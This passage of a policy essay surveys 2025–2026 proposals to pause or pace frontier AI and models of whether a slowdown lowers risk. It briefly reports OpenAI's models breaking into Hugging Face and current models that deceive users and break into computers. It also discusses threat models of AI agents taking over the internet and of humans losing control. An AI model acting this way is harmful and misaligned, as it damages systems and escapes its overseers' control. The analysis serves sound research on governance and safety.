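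The halt could last for decades. World leaders might lift it once alignment researchers had a long record of solving problems, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. Any further development might then happen in a single, globally monitored project.

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose would end the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets and give governments powers they could abuse. They think the current path is more dangerous even for liberty, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also admit that there isn't yet the political will for an agreement, so they suggest starting with openness between governments and building from there.

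Their draft relies on stopping dangerous systems before anyone trains them. If existing models could automate much of AI research, they write, governments would also have to control how people used those models, which would require more intrusive checks. Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry, so an agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to be stricter than the 2025 draft.

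### Pause first, then negotiate

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project also wants a deal between the United States and China, but one that lets AI keep improving. Its *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction." According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but do think they can delay it until the world is ready.

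Plan A is a slowdown only compared with what the team expects without it. The economy would still roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the American government becomes convinced that AI is out of control but fears that China will continue if America stops alone. A joint system of regulation solves that problem. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the project's researchers, recommends first pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. He would accept either Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

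If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened, Lifland would fall back on Plan B. American companies would resume work, but as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. The talks couldn't take long, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

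The project has also suggested rules that could start in the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that these rules would also slow AI development in China, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that a company can use to make its AI models more capable. Each company would regularly publish figures on how it uses its computing power, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company that devotes 64% of its computing power to making models more capable would have to cut that to 15% and use the rest for serving customers, safety research and other purposes. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence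 explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange a longer-lasting agreement.

### Pacing without a pause

By the summer of 2026, people at the AI companies had begun to talk about "pacing". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines this as choosing how fast AI develops and changing the speed as circumstances require, whereas a pause halts progress and later restarts it, perhaps from a worse position. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice, so opponents can attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that wouldn't arrive.

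In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the first big statement in favour of pacing, and the total soon passed 1,200. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

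In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. The letter appeared soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a breach that alarmed people throughout the industry.

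Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the employees turned to the government. Each company fears losing to its rivals if it slows down alone, so they all race even if they would all prefer to slow down.

Amodei published his own plan in September. He had become convinced that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also made him fear that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even one or two extra years for alignment research would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

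His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

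In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks both before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block its training or release if it posed an unacceptable danger to the public.

The most novel part of Anthropic CEO Amodei's plan would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a trial version of only 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

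Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

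Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects AI to bring enormous benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that last point. His view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when it supported a pause if several leading labs in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei could think that nobody will meet this condition, which would make a pause infeasible, but it isn't clear why a pause that did meet it would be undesirable.

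### Lifland's reply

Lifland welcomed much of Amodei's November plan, including the evaluators and the government's power to block models. His main objection was that Amodei seemed to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he doesn't see how the United States could do it without an international agreement.

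He also estimated how much time each of Amodei's measures would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research would continue in the meantime. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, from a model built by people who want a much longer slowdown. But they show how a delay can be expensive for a company and hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives.

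Lifland would rather cap the computing power that goes into AI research than rely on blocking models that seem unsafe. His colleague Alek Westover explains why in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). Under the system he criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that its model is safe, or stop until it can. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He also thinks nobody yet knows what a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model would look like, so auditors under pressure would probably approve models they shouldn't.

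Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a rationalist blogger who follows AI closely, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei starts by asserting, without argument, that careful work can make AI safe.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it restricts | For how long | Who must agree | How others check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI labs | No detailed method | The end of the period |
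| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general systems | No fixed limit | Governments worldwide | An international agency | Guaranteed safety |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | No fixed limit | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI draft | Large training runs and research on general AI | Possibly decades | The US and China, then other countries | Chip tracking, inspections and interviews | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse |
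| Plan A | The speed of progress towards superintelligence | Until 2040 in the scenario | The US and China | Joint regulation | Enough progress on alignment |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | Computing power used to improve models | Until a stronger agreement replaces it | AI companies or their government | Audited disclosures | A longer-lasting agreement |
| Employee letter | Nothing yet | Not specified | The US and other governments | Tools still to be developed | Not specified |
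| Amodei's November plan | Unsafe models, and using new models to build the next | 60 to 90 days for each wait | The US Congress | Government tests and evaluators inside companies | The end of the wait, or adequate safety |

Effective altruists and longtermists support several of these proposals but wrote only some of them. Lifland has long written on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Wildeford co-founded Rethink Priorities, a research group in the movement. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are primarily rationalists, while Soares has endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of effective altruism. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy before he founded Anthropic, but his arguments are about curing disease, defending democracy and dangers in the next few years. None of the proposals depends on longtermism. Scher and colleagues base their case on the claim that even a 10% chance of human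 extinction is unacceptable. They also point out that people who aren't worried about misalignment might support a halt for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment.

### Congress and public opinion

No major American bill to regulate the most advanced AI has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three leading proposals in Congress, none of which would impose a general pause. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and states could keep stronger laws.

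Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to pacing because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028. In September, Amodei feared that AI agents could become able to take over the internet within a year.

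Amodei also wants Congress to leave states free to pass tougher laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. To restrain China, Amodei backs three further bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The Trump administration has held models back without a new law. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan reports that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

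In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of every party, age group and gender said it was too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). The question didn't mention a pause, a treaty or any drawbacks of slowing down, so the 64% may include many people who would oppose MIRI's agreement. Many also have reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as job losses or data centres' electricity use.

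## Would a slowdown make AI safer?

If capabilities grow more slowly, researchers can finish more safety work before each new generation of AI arrives. Many critics accept this but think a slowdown would also do harm, for example by letting unused chips pile up or helping a rival catch up.

### What the extra time has to achieve

Waiting has a cost even if everyone cooperates. People go without the benefits of better AI, and they go on living with dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence might help to remove. Carlsmith puts the existential risk from everything except AI at roughly 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would end that risk, another year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks the first few years would easily achieve this, though perhaps not the following decades.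 (Bostrom has done a similar sum that counts only people alive today.)

This reasoning counts against waiting for proof of safety. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, and research lowers it by two percentage points in the first year of a pause and by half as much each following year. In the sixth year the gain would be below 0.1 points, so the pause should end after five years, with a risk of about 6% remaining. On these assumptions, waiting longer would be more dangerous, though many people would find a 6% risk unacceptable.

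A slowdown therefore needs some way to decide when to go on. Carlsmith calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". He would prefer restraint at each new level of capability, with standards developers can meet, to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. Within one country, he thinks a regulator could judge each company's evidence of safety, much as regulators do for aircraft.

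A plain halt is easier to agree on and enforce. But if it started to fail after three years, governments would suddenly need an approval process that nobody had developed.

### Could going faster be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question the assumption that standing still is safe. If dangerous technology already exists, people run some risk every year that they stay at the present level. Getting through the dangerous levels sooner means spending fewer years at each. The total risk, X, is

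X = ∫ δ(A) / g(A) dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and g(A) is how fast technology advances through it. The chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X).

Suppose a dangerous stage of technological development lasts 40 years and carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 18%. If people get through the stage twice as fast, the chance falls to under 10%. If they stop halfway and stay there forever, the annual risk continues and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

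Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. One of the paper's own examples is training an AI system whose effects are unknown but immediate. Taking such steps faster doesn't change the total risk if each step carries a fixed risk, but it can increase the total if taking them in quick succession makes each one riskier.

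Faster technological growth can also do harm if safety improves with time rather than with technology. In another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls with the inverse square of time. Humanity may survive if technology grows more slowly than linearly, because the total risk is then finite, but faster-than-linear growth makes the total infinite and humanity certain not to survive. Supporters of a slowdown have something like this in mind when they say that capabilities are advancing faster than alignment.

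The argument from wealth also assumes that humans still control the economy, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out, and an AI takeover would end that control.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a change in the pace of technology as a whole. They give a strong reason not to freeze all progress forever, but much less reason to oppose delaying one kind of AI by a few years while medicine, energy and safety research continue.

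### What a year's pause does in one model

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both kinds of danger into a model of a leading AI company. The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The term h is the monthly danger of having a model of the current capability in the world, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, so k × speed is the danger from the steps taken in a month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both dangers for the current model and all later ones.

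Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control along the way. A 75% chance means that the monthly hazard rates add up to 1.386, since 1 − e^(−1.386) is 75%. Gan assumes that half of this total comes from having dangerous models and half from the steps between them. Three quarters of the total falls in the last three months.

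Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing. The company pauses for 12 months at the start, when its model is still fairly safe.

1. Exposure while waiting. "Exposure" is the danger that builds up just from having the current model around. It is 0.00235 a month, so 12 months add 0.028.
2. Exposure saved afterwards. The company's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so it restarts with four times as much. It then moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each, which saves 0.201.
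3. The new total. 1.386 + 0.028 − 0.201 = 1.213, which is a 70% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

If the company pauses later, the model it has during the pause is more dangerous. A 12-month pause that starts after about month 12.8 raises the risk because it adds more exposure than it prevents.

Surprisingly, a pause can help even if nobody learns anything during it, but this result depends on two assumptions. Computing power has to keep growing during the pause, and a step to a stronger model has to be equally dangerous at any speed. If the danger of each step grew in proportion to the speed, the same pause would raise the chance of catastrophe to about 78%, with Gan's other figures unchanged. A permanent slowdown also does harm when safety research is useless. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power throughout raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company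 spends longer at every dangerous level.

The results are very different if safety research works. Gan assumes that each month of it removes 8.3% of all later danger. If the company also moves its freed computing power into safety research during the 12-month pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

This argument for pausing is weaker than it looks because the 8.3% is an assumption. Gan chose it so that a year's pause with an ordinary amount of safety research would bring the risk down to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's guess at what a system of outside risk assessments would achieve. Whether a pause is worth having depends largely on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that.

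The model is more useful for deciding when to pause. Some people in the field want to save any pause for later, when there will be better AI models to study. Gan tries a case that favours waiting, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting at once. Pausing too early adds little risk in this model, but a pause that starts too late can be worse than none.

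A pause may also be the wrong way to slow AI down. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pauses don't give people the most time at the most important capability levels, and would rather restrict the computing power used for AI research. In Gan's model, such a limit helps only if safety researchers use the extra months well.

Gan also tests whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling of about 5% and to delay AI by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The company has 30 months (the original 18 plus the year's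 delay). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no plan could keep both promises.

The company can keep both if research is at least 69% as productive. It would spend a year on nothing but safety, then develop AI at the original pace. By then its computing power would have quadrupled, so capability research would need an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest could go to safety. That leaves an 8% risk, but no company would volunteer for this, because customers would get no service for two and a half years.

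### Overhang and the debate of 2023

In September 2023, six months after the open letter, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate about pausing AI. In the participants' rough outline of a successful pause, governments would ban models trained with more computing power than GPT-4, monitor advanced chips at home and deny them to countries that refused to join. But the participants disagreed about what should count as a pause, whether one was possible and whether it would help.

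The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire because alignment researchers need capable models to study and would be left with old ones. She cited the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, and in her view made poor progress. She also thought alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable, so it might be impossible to halt one while advancing the other.

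She also objected that a pause would push research into secret projects and less careful countries, and that it would create an overhang. Chips would keep improving while nobody could use them to train larger models. When the pause ended, companies would use the better chips all at once, and AI might advance too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes.

Belrose's point about old models was good in 2023 but is weaker now. If a pause limited researchers to today's models, they could study systems that carry out long tasks, deceive their users and break into computers, and could use those systems to do some of the research. The years before 2020 were never much like a pause, because very few people worked on alignment then and they had little money.

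Overhang is still a serious problem for a pause with a fixed end date. In Gan's model, a company that stops for a year restarts at twice its previous speed, which is good or bad depending on whether fast steps are more dangerous than slow ones. Carlsmith proposes continuing restrictions after the restart, which would help because companies couldn't use all the new chips for capability research at once.

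A pause might also reduce chip production. In *yams s shortform*, the LessWrong user yams responds to the overhang argument by saying that AI progress has itself greatly accelerated chip manufacturing and led companies to build and restart nuclear power plants. If people stopped expecting better models, they would order fewer chips. An overhang would still build up, but more slowly than if the pause had no effect on chip production, as Gan assumes.

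Some supporters of the pause proposed in 2023 didn't think a few months would do much good on their own. They hoped one pause would make it easier to arrange another when AI was more dangerous.

### How long before a rival catches up?

A company or country that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, and as the gap closes there is less left to copy. The 12-month figure is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. In 2025, MIRI's researchers estimated about six months, which would halve the time available.

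In this model, the chance that one of the two countries causes a catastrophe is 80% if both race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months to work on safety, and to 27% if both pause. But these figures assume that the first country to finish also makes the other country's AI safe. If the follower carries on instead, the risk is 99% with a race and 94% with the lone pause. Even a two-year pause by both countries then leaves a risk of 79%, compared with 7% under the original assumption. Someone who doubts that the winner could or should control everyone else's AI has much less reason to expect a head start to make AI safer.

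Rules that make one country's AI development safer can increase the overall risk to the world. In the same model, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if there is no rival. If a rival is racing, the ceiling raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and lets the follower catch up.

An agreement between the two countries avoids this, but Gan finds that it gets harder to keep over time. Both sides stop, so the gap stays the same, but their chips keep accumulating. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated in secret would need 12 months to catch up. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more inspection.

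Gan works out how much inspection is enough. Cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1. If the other side catches a cheat in time, both go back to racing. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of this is at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time to respond gets shorter, the inspections needed to reach 32% get more expensive, until at month 18.9 they cost more than the agreement is worth. The date is very sensitive to the assumptions:

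| Change to Gan's example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| No change | Until month 18.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | Until month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |
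| Governments expect the catastrophe risks in Gan's main scenario | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

If a race is 80% likely to end in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race survivable enough that the leader would restart it.

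Gan admits that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. But an agreement does seem to need stricter inspections as it goes on, unless it also limits the supply of chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these cases.

Gan assumes that each country would most like to cheat successfully. Carlsmith, building on an argument by Grace, doubts that this has to be true. Suppose a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and only 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country should race too. If the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the country's own chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, so it should also go slowly. Each side mainly needs confidence that the other will go slowly, so politicians who announce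 that the other side is bound to cheat may cause the race they fear.

Carlsmith and Gan disagree mainly about how dangerous cheating is. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if one country cheats and 10% if neither does. If the first figure were above 34%, successful cheating would be worth less than 2.5 on his formula, and neither country would want to cheat even if nobody was watching. But leaders act on the risk they believe in, so one who thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever the other side does.

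### Research that nobody can see

Inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a few dozen people working on better algorithms. MIRI's draft agreement would ban such research, because better algorithms need less computing power to achieve the same result. If the leading AI projects paused and algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years.

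Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though automated research could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could use chip controls to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, if they tightened the limits as algorithms improved. He is much less hopeful that this would work for decades. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty banning such weapons. Surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret AI research everywhere would itself be frightening.

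If he is right, a pause could suit a plan to automate alignment research but not Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that plan to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, wait for the enhanced people to grow up, and rely on them to solve alignment at the speed of a human brain.

Green-lighting, in which an international body approves models it judges safe, makes secrets harder to protect. To judge an American model, the body might need to know how it works. If some of its staff came from China, American officials would assume that China would soon know too, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about Americans. Any secret project could then use what leaked. Governments could avoid this by sharing everything, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also approve nothing, or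 find a way for AI systems to check a model without revealing its design. Carlsmith thinks this problem could prevent an agreement even between countries that both want one.

### Who would hold the power?

Carlsmith's greatest worry about slowing AI is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator poses little of this risk, since the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can decide whether a plane is safe without owning an airline or building planes. But no neutral body could do the same job for the United States and China. Governments might merge their AI projects into one, or one country might use military superiority to impose the rules on everyone else. Whoever controlled the merged project or had military superiority could abuse that power.

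A race could concentrate power too, as MIRI's researchers argue. A slowdown gives people time to build checks on whoever controls the most powerful AI, and an agreement could divide oversight among several bodies whose powers expire on a set date. The danger depends a great deal on the plan. A government would have far more power to misuse if it monitored researchers around the world, as MIRI's draft agreement would require, than if it only made companies wait two months between models.

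Democracies could also lose ground to dictatorships. A treaty that froze every country's position would avoid this in principle, but a democracy that slowed down alone, or shared its secrets to make inspections work, would give up some of its lead. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. In his view, even if extinction would be worse, permanent dictatorship would still be too bad for them to ignore.

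Political backlash is another risk. *Just thinking through simple stuff for myself*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that people will organise against every attempt to slow AI. Companies and governments want the money and power that AI offers, and some people oppose regulation on principle. These opponents will lobby against new laws, try to repeal the ones that pass and find ways round controls on chips. A badly designed pause could do lasting damage if it annoyed millions of people without visibly improving safety.

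Most American adults already think AI is developing too fast, so a slowdown wouldn't start out unpopular, but support could fall quickly once people lost services they relied on. This is a reason to begin with measures that cause the public little disruption, such as outside testing and the means to verify a later agreement, but not a reason to wait for a disaster before acting.

### Would anyone restart?

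People who support a temporary pause usually assume that it would end. Katja Grace thinks a permanent stop is unlikely. Others expect even a short pause to stop investment in AI for a long time.

A participant in the 2023 debate thought there was a considerable chance of an indefinite ban. He cited the bans on human cloning and changes to inherited genes, which nobody knows if governments will ever lift. Development could also stop indefinitely without any law if investors withdrew. They pay for data centres because they expect the next model to earn more than the last. If a government could forbid that model for an unknown number of years, many would invest elsewhere, and the engineers would find other jobs.

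But hardly anyone was making money from human cloning when governments banned it. AI companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, and every government would worry that another was about to restart. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also thinks humanity won't have that option, because no enforcement system will work well enough for long enough. Grace's view seems more likely to be right about a pause of a year or two with clear conditions for ending it than about an open-ended one like PauseAI's.

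The fear that investment would collapse is hard to reconcile with the fear of an overhang. If investors left for ten years, companies would buy few new chips, leaving little unused computing power to cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Investors who kept paying for chips throughout the pause would do so because they expected it to end.

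## What follows if only people alive today count?

Someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to pay for preventing a catastrophe, since it could kill those people. But they have less reason to accept a long delay in building superintelligence, because many people alive today would die before getting any health benefits it might bring.

### The cost-benefit case

Governments often put a price on small reductions in people's risk of death when deciding whether to make a road safer or restrict a pollutant. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on preventing them, even if future generations don't matter.

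They take the risks over the next century from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. If such a catastrophe killed five billion people in a world of nine billion, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

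Shulman and Thornley list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and AI safety research. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value it as follows.

1. Lives saved. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points (0.1 × 5/9). Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
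2. Value of those lives. The Department of Transportation values a life at between $7 million and $16.5 million. At the lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting. If the government pays everything now and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
4. People alive today. Americans who are already alive would get about 80% of the extra years of life, worth $517 billion.

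The package is worth its cost even if only people alive today count. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. The benefits are more than twenty times the cost if we also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

The least certain number is the 0.1 points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a vast set of worlds that fit our evidence and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. For living Americans to break even, the package has to reduce the risk by about 0.08 points, so the cautious version leaves little room for error. The AI part leaves far more, because it costs at most $10 billion. On Ord's estimate of the risk, it would be worth that to living Americans if it removed only about 0.2% of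 the decade's danger from AI.

Strong longtermism would require much more than this. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a tiny reduction in the risk is worth almost any sacrifice. Governments could pay researchers in dangerous fields large salaries to do something else, or build sealed underground colonies and train the residents to restart civilisation. They could cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these projects. Cost-benefit analysis wouldn't support most of these measures, because the people paying would get too little in return.

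Shulman and Thornley don't regard that as a defect. They think voters would throw out any government that tried a strong longtermist policy, and that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would still let governments fund refuges, which do little for anyone now alive, to the extent that citizens were willing to pay for posterity's sake.

They are probably right about the voters. Whether their policy would be almost as effective depends on how many useful measures would also require large sacrifices from the present generation, and a long pause in AI might be one. They mention that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures, but don't estimate how large that loss would be.

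### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate that loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence everyone alive today will eventually die. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for diseases and for ageing.

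In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never build it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

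(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for how good the years are:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying can expect to live 1/m years. The condition is therefore that the expected value of launching, (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, exceeds the value of carrying on as we are, q₀/m₀. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the limit on x is 97.1%. If life after the launch were twice as good, it would be 98.6%.

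The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. The limit would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, and 50% if it doubled the quality of life without extending it. Both are still far higher than any risk a regulator would allow. They also assume that people must choose between building superintelligence now and never building it, when they could wait for a safer system.

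### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom next supposes that safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting makes the eventual launch safer, but some people die during the wait who might have lived for centuries. The best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer save enough lives to make up for those deaths. It comes after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

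years, where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk. If the formula gives a negative number, it's best to launch at once. For a 20% risk that research cuts by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and t* is about 0.67 years, or eight months.

Rearranging the formula gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This level, shown in the last column of the table, doesn't depend on the initial risk.

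| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Launch when the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years | 1% |

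(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but that is a misprint.)

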